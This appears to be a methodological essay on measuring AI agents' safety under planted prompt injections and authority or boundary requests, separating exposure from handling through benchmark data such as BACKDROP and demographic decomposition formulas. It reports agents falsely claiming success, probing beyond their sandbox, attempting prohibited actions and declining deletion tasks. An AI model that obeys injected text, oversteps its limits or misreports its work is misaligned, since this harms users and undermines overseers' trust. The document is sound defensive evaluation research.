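If testers assign hazards at random, the agents' choices cannot affect which hazards they face. In the email example, making each agent open a random half of the messages would give both an expected failure rate of 10%, and the testers would correctly conclude that the agents are equally skilled. This assumes that an agent handles a hazard forced on it as it would handle one it chose. It may not, since whatever made the agent want to delete a message could also make it wary after opening the message. The measured failure rate also covers hazards that the agent would never meet in use.

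Testers can instead randomise only the opportunity to open a message. They place the message in the inbox, let the agent decide whether to open it, and count failures per message delivered. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients by the drug they were assigned, including those who never took it. By this measure, the bold agent has 10 failures per 100 messages and the selective agent has 6. This correctly compares harm for that mix of messages, but it does not show whether the difference came from skill or avoidance.

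Matched environments can help separate the two. If each agent works in its own copy of the same mailbox, testers can see which messages both agents opened and compare failures on those. BACKDROP, a benchmark for language-model agents, uses matched task worlds. If an agent behaves differently from run to run, testers have to repeat the runs and estimate how likely each agent is to open each message, because a message it opens half the time does not fit neatly into any of the four groups.

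Matched environments also become different once the agents act. If one car slows down early, it may reach the next junction after the red-light runner has gone, so from then on it faces different hazards from the other car. Testers can prevent this by starting both cars from the same position at each conflict, as in the 16 Chandler cases.

An evaluator who has only logs from ordinary use may still be able to calculate bounds on an agent's failure rate. The selective agent failed on 6 of the 20 messages it opened. It could have failed on any number of the 80 it avoided, so its failure rate on all 100 lies between 6% and 86%. If the avoided messages were no harder for it than the ones it opened, the upper limit falls to 30%. The bold agent's 10% is inside even this narrower range, so the evaluator cannot tell from the logs which agent has more skill. An evaluator can also follow Leavitt and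 colleagues and ask how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Here, the gap between 10% and 30% would disappear if the selective agent's messages were, on average, three times as hard as the bold agent's.

Bounds on handling are wide because the evaluator doesn't know what would have happened if the agent had entered the hazards it avoided. To measure harm, the evaluator only needs to count the avoided hazards, since an injection that the agent never read cannot have made it do anything. For traffic policing, Knox and colleagues propose getting such a count by using highway cameras to sample from all passing cars and matching their number plates to the records of stops. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) also points out that estimating how often minority drivers get stopped requires the total number of encounters as well as the number of stops. For an email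 agent, the mail server already keeps the equivalent list, because it logs every message it delivers, including those the agent deletes unread.

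## How often language-model agents meet planted hazards

People who test language-model agents can keep a similar list because they plant the hazards themselves. To measure exposure, they also need a record of which hazards the agent reached. Lia and Dipta's benchmark of planted hazards, BACKDROP, provides this record for about 34,000 runs by 16 models.

### One task in several worlds

BACKDROP uses AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps for email, text messages, payments, shopping and so on. Each AppWorld task comes with a program that checks whether the agent left the apps in the right state. Lia and Dipta kept 206 scenarios in which the agent has to change something. Each has three versions, which makes 618 tasks.

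Each task has several copies of its simulated world. One copy, the *twin*, contains no hazard. Up to four others contain one hazard each, and the last, the *compound*, contains all of them. Some hazards don't fit some tasks, so there are 3,678 worlds instead of 3,708. The instruction and the correct result are the same in every copy, so comparing pass rates between the twin and the other copies shows how much the hazards reduce an agent's success.

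In one task, the user asks the agent to change the password of a payment app to one the user has picked. Its compound world contains an example of each hazard:

- *Authority*: someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. Here, a friend suggests a different password.
- *Injection*: text in a record asks for something outside the task. Here, an email from a lookalike address asks for the new password.
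- *Boundary*: a message asks the agent to change or send something in an app that the task doesn't need. Here, another friend wants the password by text message.
- *Fault*: the agent's own request returns an error that leaves open whether the change went through. The agent should check before it tries again.

The friends have no right to change what the user asked for, even if they mean no harm. The agent's instructions are to do only what the user explicitly requests.

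Thirteen models attempted every world four times and three attempted each world once, totaling 202,290 runs. The average pass rate fell from 69.5% on the twins to 31.3% on the compounds. On its own, the authority message eliminated 42.2% of the passes the models had achieved on the twins, compared with 21.8% for the fault, 19.3% for the boundary request and 9.7% for the injection. The models' ranking also changed, with GPT-6 Astra placing fifth on the twins and first on the compounds.

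Violations are counted separately from passes because an agent can finish its task and still do something it shouldn't. A program finds violations by reading the final state of the apps, the log of the agent's requests and the agent's messages. It correctly classified 21 test runs with known outcomes, and two language models that each read 200 whole runs agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts.

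### What reached the agent

Whenever the agent queries an app, the app returns some text. BACKDROP records whether each planted message appears in the text that came back. The log therefore shows which of the hazards the agent encountered. These are the results for the compound worlds, averaged over the 16 models:

| Hazard | Message reached the agent | Violation, all runs | Violation, only runs the message reached |
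|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 77.4% | 37.1% | 46.2% |
| Injection | 56.0% | 10.2% | 19.5% |
| Boundary | 64.7% | 18.0% | 23.9% |

Each hazard occurs once per world, so the first column gives exposure per run. The last column gives the handling failure rate. The agent never saw 44% of the injections, and it followed about one in five of those it did see. Someone who had only the middle column might wrongly conclude that agents resist about 90% of injections. Lia and Dipta likewise point out that an evaluation that does not check whether the injected text reached the agent counts injections the agent never saw together with those it refused.

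The first and last columns do not multiply exactly to the middle one, partly because agents sometimes commit the same violation without having seen the message, such as by paying the wrong person by mistake. In runs where the message never arrived, this happened 7.1% of the time for authority, 4.7% for boundary and 0.2% for injection, so it affects the injection figures least.

The table has no row for the fault. The error is a reply to the agent's request, so Lia and Dipta treat it as reaching the agent in every run. BACKDROP is therefore an ordinary hazard-conditioned test for that hazard.

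Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of compound runs in which the message reached the agent, and the second is the share of those runs with a violation.

| Model | Clean tasks passed | Authority | Injection | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 33.1% | 54% / 41% | 44% / 22% | 35% / 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.6% | 69% / 51% | 53% / 31% | 53% / 30% |
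| GLM-5 | 65.6% | 67% / 52% | 47% / 33% | 43% / 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 84% / 49% | 59% / 14% | 67% / 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 96% / 20% | 69% / 1% | 94% / 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 98% / 55% | 75% / 19% | 94% / 28% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 96% / 37% | 71% / 0% | 94% / 35% |

Claude Fable 5.1, the most capable model on clean tasks, met injections in 71% of its runs and followed almost none of them. It met boundary requests in 94% of runs and complied with 35% of those it met. The weakest model, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, met boundary requests in only 35% of runs and complied with 9% of those. But it also failed two thirds of the clean tasks, so its low exposure is not a reason to prefer it.

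### Why stronger agents meet more hazards

Across the 16 models, those that pass more clean tasks also tend to receive more of the planted messages. The correlation between the two rates is 0.97 for authority messages (95% interval, 0.92 to 0.99) and 0.95 for both injection and boundary messages. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the models as independent, although 11 of the 16 come from three developers. Each model that passed less than 66% of clean tasks received the authority message in 50% to 70% of its runs, and each model that passed more than 79% received it in 84% to 98%.

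Lia and Dipta report this pattern but do not test an explanation for it. The most likely explanation is that doing the work properly involves reading. An agent that guesses after one query will miss hazards it would have come across by opening the inbox, going through every page of results and looking for details relevant to the task.

The run logs fit this explanation and rule out lack of time as the reason weaker models missed the messages. Qwen3.5 122B-A10B seems to have stopped early because it judged the task complete. It usually ended the run itself and reached the 70-step limit in only 1.3% of its compound runs. In 96% of the compound runs it failed, it told the user that it had succeeded.

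More capable models also tend to handle injections better once they meet them. The eight weakest models followed between 16% and 33% of the injections they read, while six of the eight strongest followed 17% or less. More capable models don't tend to handle boundary requests better. A more capable model can therefore do either more or less harm overall, depending on which hazards its work contains.

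### How far the testers set exposure

The main caveat about these figures is that, in 195 of the 206 scenarios, Lia and Dipta added a sentence to the instructions in which the user tells the agent to open the messages where most of the hazards lie. In the password task, for example, the user mentions possible emails about the change and asks the agent to look at the latest ones first. The twin includes the same sentence, so the addition does not distort the comparison between the worlds.

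Agents therefore often met the hazards by following the user's instructions, and often missed them by skipping part of those instructions. More capable models follow instructions more completely, which could produce a strong correlation between capability and exposure even if these models were no more likely to explore unprompted. The exposure figures apply to agents whose users tell them to check the inbox, so they are not an estimate of how often agents would meet such messages if they chose what to read.

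The added sentence was meant to get agents to read a message from someone with no authority over the task, so that Lia and Dipta could see how the agents responded. It fell well short of making exposure the same in every run, since some models still missed the authority message in half their runs. It also did not direct agents to every hazard. About a third of the injections were in places such as product listings, payment notes and files instead of emails or texts, which may be one reason injections reached agents least often. Running the same worlds with and without the sentence would show how much of the exposure comes from the agents' own choices.

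The damage also depended on where the injection was placed. The models failed 3.6% of the tasks they had previously passed when the injection was in an email, compared with 24.3% when it was in a text message. These figures alone don't show whether the agents read the text messages more often or were more willing to obey them.

Some testers deliberately give the agent no choice about whether to meet a hazard. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) put each planted text in a source that the agent has to consult for its task. Their attackers are people such as a buyer in a refund dispute, who can write to the agent but cannot know what its user will ask it to do, and so cannot be sure that it will reach the text at the right moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each text with a task that leads to it and measured the effect "given that alignment". Over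 90 cases and five models, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had no added defence. This figure is a handling failure rate, and the same attacks would succeed less often in ordinary use, because many tasks would never lead the agent to the planted text.

Zhang and colleagues also traced whether an attack stopped before its text reached the agent, at the agent, or when the agent tried to act. This helps in judging defences, because a filter that deletes suspicious text lowers exposure without making the agent better at handling what gets through. The filter they tested cut the success rate of attacks that gave the agent a false goal to 2.4%. Attacks that misled the agent about what it was looking at still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those that misled it about the current state of affairs succeeded 12.1% of the time.

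### Where in a task the injection sits

Exposure also depends on how far into a task the hazard lies. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, wrote 20 scenarios that each call for three tools in a set order, such as searching for a file, reading it and making a note. Rashidi then moved the injection from the output of the first tool to that of the second, and so on up to a fifth. With GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, the results were:

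| Step with the injection | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Runs that followed it | Success rate | Share followed when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

When the injection was placed at the second step or later, most unsuccessful attacks failed because the agent finished its task before reaching the injection. In one scenario, the user asked what meetings were coming up that week. The agent checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that held the injection.

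The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent reached the injection, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it followed the injection. This is 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at the first step and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at the second. If the agent had kept following 67% of the injections it reached, the success rate would still have fallen to 23%, so nearly all of the drop between the two steps comes from the agent reaching fewer injections.

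The agent also seems to grow more resistant later in a task, but the evidence is weak. Only seven runs reached the injection at each of the second and third steps, and the results at those steps differ by two cases. Rashidi points out that the scenarios in which an agent gets that far may also differ from the rest (a selection effect). The zeros at the fourth and fifth steps are even weaker evidence, because no task needs more than three tools and only an agent that made unnecessary calls could reach those steps.

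Rashidi's encounter counts are cruder than BACKDROP's. Rashidi compares the number of tools the agent called with the position of the injection, without checking whether the injected text reached the agent. The agent does not always call the tools in the planned order. In one run, it called the third tool first and immediately followed the injection.

Two further tests on the same scenarios help separate exposure from handling. When the injection at the first step was reworded, its success rate ranged from 25% to 75% across wordings, but only one or two of the 20 runs per version never reached it. The wording therefore appears to affect only handling, although with so few runs, none of the differences from the original wording is statistically significant. Varying the agent's turn limit from three to seven made almost no difference, because the agent stops when it considers the task finished.

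Claude Haiku 4.5 followed no injections at any step. At the first step, it answered without calling any tool in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have met the injection. In the other 11 it called at least one tool, so it could have met the injection, but it did not obey. Those 11 runs suggest a true rate of at most about a quarter, which does not support Rashidi's warning that Haiku's 0% would "collapse toward" GPT-4o-mini's 60% if its job forced it to use tools every time. The nine runs without tool calls show how an agent can achieve a low attack rate by doing little. In four of them the task was to delete something, and Haiku declined or suggested that the user do it by hand.

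Rashidi also recommends checking the first tool's output above all, since 12 of the 18 successful injections were there. That share comes from a test that placed the same number of injections at every step. If real attackers mostly reach documents that agents open second or third, checking the first output would catch much less. The study used 20 short scenarios and two small, older models, so it is best read as a demonstration that position changes exposure. It doesn't measure the size of that effect for current agents, which often work through far longer sequences.

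### Engaging with planted content and completing the harm

There may be several steps between meeting a hazard and doing harm, and an agent can stop at any of them. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites that contained planted pop-ups, adverts and other distractions. It recorded engagement, meaning whether the agent clicked on the planted element, and whether the harmful change was in place at the end of the run.

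Agents engaged with pop-ups in 52.4% of runs but completed the harmful goal in 17.1%. For distracting page elements the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. So at most about a third of the runs in which an agent clicked on a pop-up ended in the harm the attacker wanted. (Huang and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 20.4%, but it includes attacks placed in the user's own instruction, so it should not be set against the engagement figures.)

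Whether engagement counts as exposure or handling depends on when the encounter begins. Clicking on the pop-up is a first handling error if the encounter begins when the pop-up appears, but it is what exposes the agent if the encounter begins on arrival at a page the attacker controls. Huang and colleagues lean towards the second view, warning that an agent that clicks and then gives up may still have met further malicious content. Evaluators can use either definition but need to apply the same one to every agent. The engagement rate also does not show whether the pop-up was ever on the agent's screen, so it does not separate ignoring a hazard from never seeing it.

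Models differed far more in engagement than in BACKDROP's reading rates. The average engagement rate was 43.5%, with GPT-4o at 74.6%, GPT-6.1 Sol at 4.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.9%. Two recent models had the lowest rates here, whereas the strongest models in BACKDROP met the most hazards. These results are compatible, because an agent has to read messages to do its job but does not have to click on an advert. Greater capability probably increases exposure to hazards that an agent has to encounter to do its work and reduces exposure to hazards it can recognise and avoid.

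Despite their low engagement, those two models were vulnerable when the attacker could add text to the user's instruction, which an agent has to read. These attacks succeeded in 32.5% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol and 32.9% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### What other evaluations record

Many evaluations do not publish enough detail to separate these stages. For example, *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs, and one of its two scoring methods counts 5.6% of them as full attacker successes. Its outcome table combines "failure" and "not reached" in a single row, which holds 92.4% of the runs. According to the accompanying text, the planted content reached the model in 21.6% of all runs without the attack achieving either its full or its partial goal.

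*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) audits 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 to check whether each recorded enough to estimate how an agent's risk builds up over a run. In this audit, "exposure" means the number of attempts, such as tool calls or turns, that the agent may make before the test ends, not the number of hazards it meets.

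The number of attempts matters because the chance of overstepping a limit grows with it. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a probability *e* of doing something out of bounds, and a probability *h* of ending the run in any way, including that one. If both stay constant, then over *K* attempts

P(out of bounds) = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

If an agent has a 1% chance per attempt of going out of bounds and a 1% chance of finishing properly, *h* is 2%. The agent goes out of bounds in 9% of runs limited to 10 attempts and in 43% of runs limited to 100. A rate measured at one limit therefore cannot show how often the agent would go out of bounds with a longer one.

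By this standard, 30 of the 102 evaluations have a usable measure of exposure, because they count attempts in a unit smaller than a whole run and either vary the limit or allow at least five attempts. Another 19 can support a result only for the one limit they used. The remaining 53 count only whole runs or tasks, or state no limit in the unit they count. In 79 evaluations, an agent that ran out of attempts is indistinguishable from one that failed. The evaluations use 17 different units, so even good figures from two of them may not be comparable.

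Only 23 evaluations distinguish attempts that the environment blocked from attempts that took effect, although the difference can be large. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and carried it out in 3. No evaluation published everything needed for the full estimate.

The exact counts are uncertain. When a second person independently re-read 30 of the evaluations, the two readers agreed on the unit of an attempt in only half. Bouke then had 50 of the 102 re-coded under tighter rules, but the rest depend on a single reading. The audit also did not check whether evaluations measure how often agents meet hazards, so the 30 is not a count of those that do. An evaluation can count every tool call without recording whether any call returned planted text.

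Inconsistent measurement makes it hard to choose an agent from published results. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and found that most test agents in sandboxes with constrained capabilities. They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. The four benchmarks cover different risks, so the disagreement need not come from differences in exposure, but a model's rank on one is still a poor guide to its rank on another.

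### Following agents as a cohort

Epidemiologists could not order anyone to smoke, so they enrolled large groups, recorded who chose to smoke, and tracked who fell ill. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) proposes studying agents the same way. Every agent receives the same tasks in the same order, but nobody tells it how to behave. The researchers log what it does and look for habits that precede trouble.

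In one experiment, 200 agents built on nine models each worked through 18 data-analysis tasks. The task folders included files the agent did not need. The instructions listed the files it needed but did not forbid opening the others. Opening an unneeded file counted as curiosity. Going beyond the folder, such as by searching the rest of the system or trying actions the environment blocked, counted as probing.

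Agents were curious in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probed in 18%. Once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of later probing were 1.96 times as high as those of an agent that had never been curious (95% interval, 1.08 to 3.55), after adjustment for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing. Jiang and Colditz caution that it may not, since something they did not measure could lead to both. The lower end of the interval is also close to 1, the value that would mean no association.

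Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the other twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. An agent's behavior can therefore change over a series of tasks even when its model stays the same, so a measurement from the first few tasks may not hold later.

Agents built on the same model also differ from one another. In a second cohort of 106 agents, Jiang and Colditz compared pairs that shared a model and worked on the same task. In 19% of these pairs, only one agent gave the right answer. Exposure to planted hazards may vary between runs in the same way.

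This study uses "exposure" in yet another sense, the medical one of a suspected cause, which here is the agent's own curiosity. The results do not include how many hazards the agents met, and Jiang and Colditz add that the frequencies in their simulated workplace may differ from those of agents in real use. Their set-up does have an advantage over BACKDROP's for measuring avoidance, because these agents were free to leave the extra files closed, while BACKDROP's users mostly tell the agent to read the messages that contain the hazards. If testers planted hazards in some of those files, they could use the same logs to count how many each agent met per task through its own choices.

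## Splitting a difference in harm between exposure and handling

Once testers know how often each of two agents meets a hazard and how often it then fails, they can calculate how much of the difference in harm comes from exposure and how much from handling. Demographers solved the same problem for death rates, which depend on both the mix of ages in a population and how often people of each age die.

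### Kitagawa's formula

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published the standard solution in 1955. For two agents that face one kind of hazard, with equal harm per failure, it becomes:

exposure part = difference in exposure × average of the two handling failure rates

handling part = difference in handling failure rate × average of the two exposures

The exposure and handling parts always add up to the full difference between the agents. As Keiding and Clayton explain, Kitagawa treated the two populations symmetrically instead of making one the standard. The handling part is the difference that would remain if both agents had the average of their two exposures. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) describes the same equivalence for death rates.

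BACKDROP's authority hazard, in which someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, makes a good test case. Lia and Dipta do not split the differences between models, so the calculations here are new, but they use the published rates for the compound worlds:

| Model | Exposure | Handling failure rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.96 | 0.20 | 19.2% |
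| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 35.5% |

The products for Fable and Qwen differ by 20 percentage points. The exposure part is 0.46 × 0.34, or 15.6 points, and the handling part is 0.06 × 0.73, or 4.4 points. So nearly four fifths of the difference comes from Fable reading the message more often. Qwen also gets far less work done, passing 40% of the clean tasks.

Compared with Qwen, Astra's higher exposure adds 11.7 points to its product and its better handling removes 8.0. The two products therefore differ by less than 4 points, which makes the models look about equally safe. If both models had to read every message, Astra would commit about a third fewer violations than Qwen.

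The handling part of the first comparison is uncertain because Fable attempted each world only once and encountered the message only about 580 times. A rough calculation that treats every run as independent gives a range of 1 to 11 points for the true difference in failure rate between Fable and Qwen, so the handling part could be anywhere from 1 to 8 points. The exposure part is more precise, at about 14 to 17 points.

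### Changing one factor at a time

The averages in Kitagawa's formula may look arbitrary. To see where they come from, start with Qwen's two rates and replace them with Fable's one at a time:

| | Exposure changed first | Handling changed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due to exposure | 0.46 × 0.31 = 14.3 points | 0.46 × 0.37 = 17.0 points | 15.6 points |
| Due to handling | 0.06 × 0.96 = 5.8 points | 0.06 × 0.50 = 3.0 points | 4.4 points |

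Both orders explain the whole difference, but they divide it differently. Whichever factor changes second gets an extra 2.8 points, the product of the two differences (0.46 × 0.06). These points arise only because Fable both reads the message more often and follows it more often after reading it. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that Kitagawa also had a version with this interaction as a third component.

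Averaging over every possible order gives the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains among its members. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, turned it into a general method for splitting differences. With two factors, there are two orders. The difference in exposure is multiplied by one agent's failure rate in the first order and by the other agent's failure rate in the second, so the average equals Kitagawa's exposure part. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, derives the same result for any prediction model, including machine-learning models.

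If severity also differs, there are three factors and six orders. Simple averages then leave a remainder, equal to a quarter of the product of the three differences. The Shapley value avoids this by weighting the combinations unequally. For agents 1 and 2 with failure rates f and severities s,

exposure part = difference in exposure × [(f₁s₁ + f₂s₂)/3 + (f₁s₂ + f₂s₁)/6]

Banks have a similar problem when a forecast of loan losses is wrong. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the error among three models, which predict how many borrowers default, how much the bank loses on each default, and how many borrowers repay early. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the method for economic models because removing inputs one at a time often gives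 results that depend on the order of removal.

For a single hazard, ratios avoid the question of order. *Gender and age differences in components of traffic-related pedestrian death rates* compares groups of pedestrians by multiplying the ratios of their exposure, collisions per unit of exposure, and deaths per collision. By the same method, Fable's product of exposure and failure rate is 2.3 times Qwen's, because its exposure is 1.9 times as high and its failure rate is 1.2 times as high. Astra's exposure is also 1.9 times Qwen's, but its failure rate is 0.65 times as high. However, ratios do not show how many violations are involved, and an evaluator cannot add them across hazards.

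### Violations without an encounter

The calculation so far leaves out violations that agents commit by mistake, without having read the message. With these included, the published violation rates over all runs that carry the hazard are 20% for Qwen, 36% for Fable and 19% for Astra. This reduces the gap between Fable and Qwen from 20 points to 16, and moves Astra from 4 points worse than Qwen to about 1 point better.

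Most of the discrepancy comes from Qwen. Its overall rate is 4.5 points above its product, and it missed the message in half its runs, so about 9% of those runs must have ended in the violation anyway. (The published figures are rounded, so the share could be anywhere from 7% to 11%.) Reading the message therefore raised Qwen's violation rate from about 9% to 31%. If the exposure part is calculated as though the rate without reading the message were zero, it includes some violations that would have happened anyway.

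The corrected formula is

exposure part = difference in exposure × average of (failure rate with an encounter − failure rate without one)

This is still Kitagawa's method, with the runs grouped by whether they had an encounter. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) uses the Shapley value to derive the same expression for an average across business and non-business accounts.

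The agents may also differ in how often they commit the violation without an encounter, which requires a third part: that difference times the average share of runs without an encounter. Fable and Astra each missed the message in only about 24 runs, too few to estimate the rate. If it was 9% for them too, the third part is zero and the results are:

| | Fable minus Qwen, simple | Fable minus Qwen, corrected | Astra minus Qwen, simple | Astra minus Qwen, corrected |
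|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure part | +15.6 | +11.5 | +11.7 | +7.6 |
| Handling part | +4.4 | +4.4 | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Total, in points | +20.0 | +15.9 | +3.7 | −0.4 |

The corrected totals match the published overall rates to within rounding. Exposure still accounts for most of the difference between Fable and Qwen, but Astra's higher exposure and better handling now almost exactly cancel out. Injections need almost no correction, because agents hardly ever followed one by accident.

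### The choice of reference group

An analyst can instead multiply the difference in exposure by one agent's failure rate, rather than by the average of the two. That agent is called the *reference group*, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In BACKDROP, injections reached Fable in 71% of runs and Qwen3.5 35B-A3B in 42%. Qwen followed 16% of the injections it read, and Fable followed 0%, to the nearest percent. The extra 29 points of exposure account for 4.6 points of violations at Qwen's failure rate and none at Fable's. Kitagawa's formula gives 2.3 points, which is accurate for neither model.

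Economists regularly face this choice when they use the *Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973 to study wage differences. For each group, the analyst fits a regression that predicts wages from characteristics such as education. The "explained" part of the wage gap is the difference in average characteristics multiplied by the reference group's regression coefficients. The rest is "unexplained".

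Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the regression method. The two give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is categorical, the analyst fits an ordinary linear regression, and both methods use the same reference. Kitagawa's method needs only published rates, so it works on BACKDROP's tables. The regression method usually requires individual records, but these would let an evaluator adjust for the app, wording and position of each planted message at once.

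With a single hazard and no accidental violations, the choice of reference changes the size of the exposure part but not its direction. A failure rate cannot be negative, so higher exposure never counts as an advantage. With several hazards the direction can change too. Suppose two agents do the same work but meet different mixes of fake invoices and malicious web pages:

| | Invoices met per 1,000 tasks | Failure rate on invoices | Pages met per 1,000 tasks | Failure rate on pages | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
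|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 40 | 5% | 10 | 20% | 4 |
| Agent Q | 10 | 20% | 40 | 5% | 4 |

P's mix of hazards causes 4.5 fewer failures per 1,000 tasks than Q's mix at P's failure rates, but 4.5 more at Q's failure rates. The Shapley split averages these differences to zero, and the handling part is also zero. If either agent had to work with the other's mix, it would fail 8.5 times per 1,000 tasks, more than twice as often as now. An evaluator who saw only the averages would miss this and think the agents interchangeable.

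Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, found a reversal of this kind in hospital data. They looked at intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, among whom men died 3.5 percentage points more often than women. (The gap itself was not statistically significant.) They asked how much of it came from differences in age, type of intensive-care unit, and measurements on admission such as blood pressure and temperature:

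| Reference group | Explained by patients' characteristics | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Men | −0.7 points | +4.2 points |

A doctor using women as the reference would conclude that the men arrived in a more dangerous condition, but with men as the reference, the same differences seem to protect the men slightly or have no effect. The result changes because some measurements, including heart rate, predict higher mortality in one sex and lower mortality in the other. Only the +2.1 is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the data better support the claim that the conclusion depends on the reference than the claim that it truly reverses.

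Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets, but either estimate was significant at the 5% level in only 2 of those. With TabPFN, a large pretrained model, the figures were 76 and 19, so a more flexible model did not solve the problem. A hundred of the subsets were random samples of the same patients, so these counts do not show how common reversals are elsewhere. If all regression coefficients were equally likely, the explained part would change sign half the time. With linear regression it did so in only 11 of the 139 subsets, probably because most risk factors affect risk in the same direction for both sexes.

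Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report the result for both reference groups. They object to the Shapley average because it can make two large, opposite effects look like a small one, as with agents P and Q. Following their advice takes an evaluator of agents little extra work, since both versions use the same four numbers. For the authority hazard, the exposure part of the simple comparison between Fable and Qwen is 14.3 or 17.0 points, depending on the reference group, so the conclusion holds either way. Counting the three planted messages together would not change the direction either, because Fable met each of them more often than Qwen did.

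### Differences that end up in the wrong part

The handling part can be large even when two agents have the same skill. Suppose both agents follow 30% of the malicious requests they read in text messages and 10% of those they read in emails. Each reads 50 such requests per 100 tasks, but the first reads 40 in texts and 10 in emails, while the second reads 10 in texts and 40 in emails. The first agent fails 13 times and the second fails 7 times. Because both have the same number of encounters, Kitagawa's formula attributes all 6 extra failures to handling.

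An evaluator can fix this by treating texts and emails as separate hazards. The extra 30 texts then add 9 failures and the 30 missing emails remove 3, so all 6 come from exposure. BACKDROP suggests that such distinctions matter. Boundary requests cost the models 23.5% of the tasks they had previously passed when they came by text message, but 8.3% when they came by email. Authority requests cost about 46% in either, but only 6% in payment notes. (These losses reflect exposure as well as handling, and the tasks differed too.)

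Finer categories leave fewer encounters in each, and they can't account for differences in difficulty that aren't labeled. The half of the authority messages that Qwen read may have been easier or harder to refuse than the ones it missed, so part of the 4.4 points attributed to Fable's handling could come from which messages Qwen read. An analyst with the run logs could check this by comparing the models only in worlds where both read the message.

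Some methods that divide the handling part further, by feature, can introduce errors. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) tests two popular techniques for breaking down a machine-learning model's predictions, functional ANOVA and accumulated local effects. In each pair of populations tested, the outcome depended on the features in exactly the same way, so a correct method would attribute none of the difference in outcomes to that relationship, but both techniques attributed some of the difference to it.

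In the simplest example, the outcome is the sum of two features, and the first feature averages zero in one population and μ in the other. Functional ANOVA measures each feature's effect relative to its average in that population. The first feature's effect therefore seems to differ by μ between the populations, even though its relationship to the outcome is the same in both. An opposite error in the constant term cancels this difference in the total, so the overall split is still correct and only the breakdown by feature is wrong. An evaluator who used functional ANOVA to find out why one agent handles hazards worse could conclude that it handles long documents worse when it only reads more of them. Kitagawa's formula for a single hazard does not have this problem.

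### Reading the parts as causes

Kitagawa's formula is arithmetic and holds for any two agents. But claiming that lower exposure would have prevented a certain number of violations requires assumptions about what would happen if someone changed the exposure.

According to Keiding and Clayton, standardised death rates rely on the assumption that, among people of the same age, the risk each person would face in either group does not depend on which group they are actually in. For agents, this means the encounters an agent would gain or lose must be about as hard for it as the ones it already has. The agents must also have worked under comparable conditions, which BACKDROP ensures by giving every model the same tasks.

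The split also requires that changing an agent's exposure doesn't change how well it handles risky situations, and this may not hold. An agent that reads the whole inbox may be better at recognising a suspicious request because it has seen the user's other correspondence. Forcing it to read less could then make it worse at handling the messages it still reads.

Researchers disagree about how much the method assumes about cause and effect. *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (2015) argues that conventional decompositions in effect assume a causal model that is probably too simple, because they adjust for things that gender or ethnicity itself influences. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, states that the Oaxaca-Blinder method assumes no causal order. These positions are compatible if the first applies to causal claims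 and the second to description. The UK study interprets the explained part as differential exposure and the unexplained part as differential vulnerability, but adds that the unexplained part includes unobserved factors. When agents are compared, the handling part likewise includes anything about the encounters that the evaluator failed to record.

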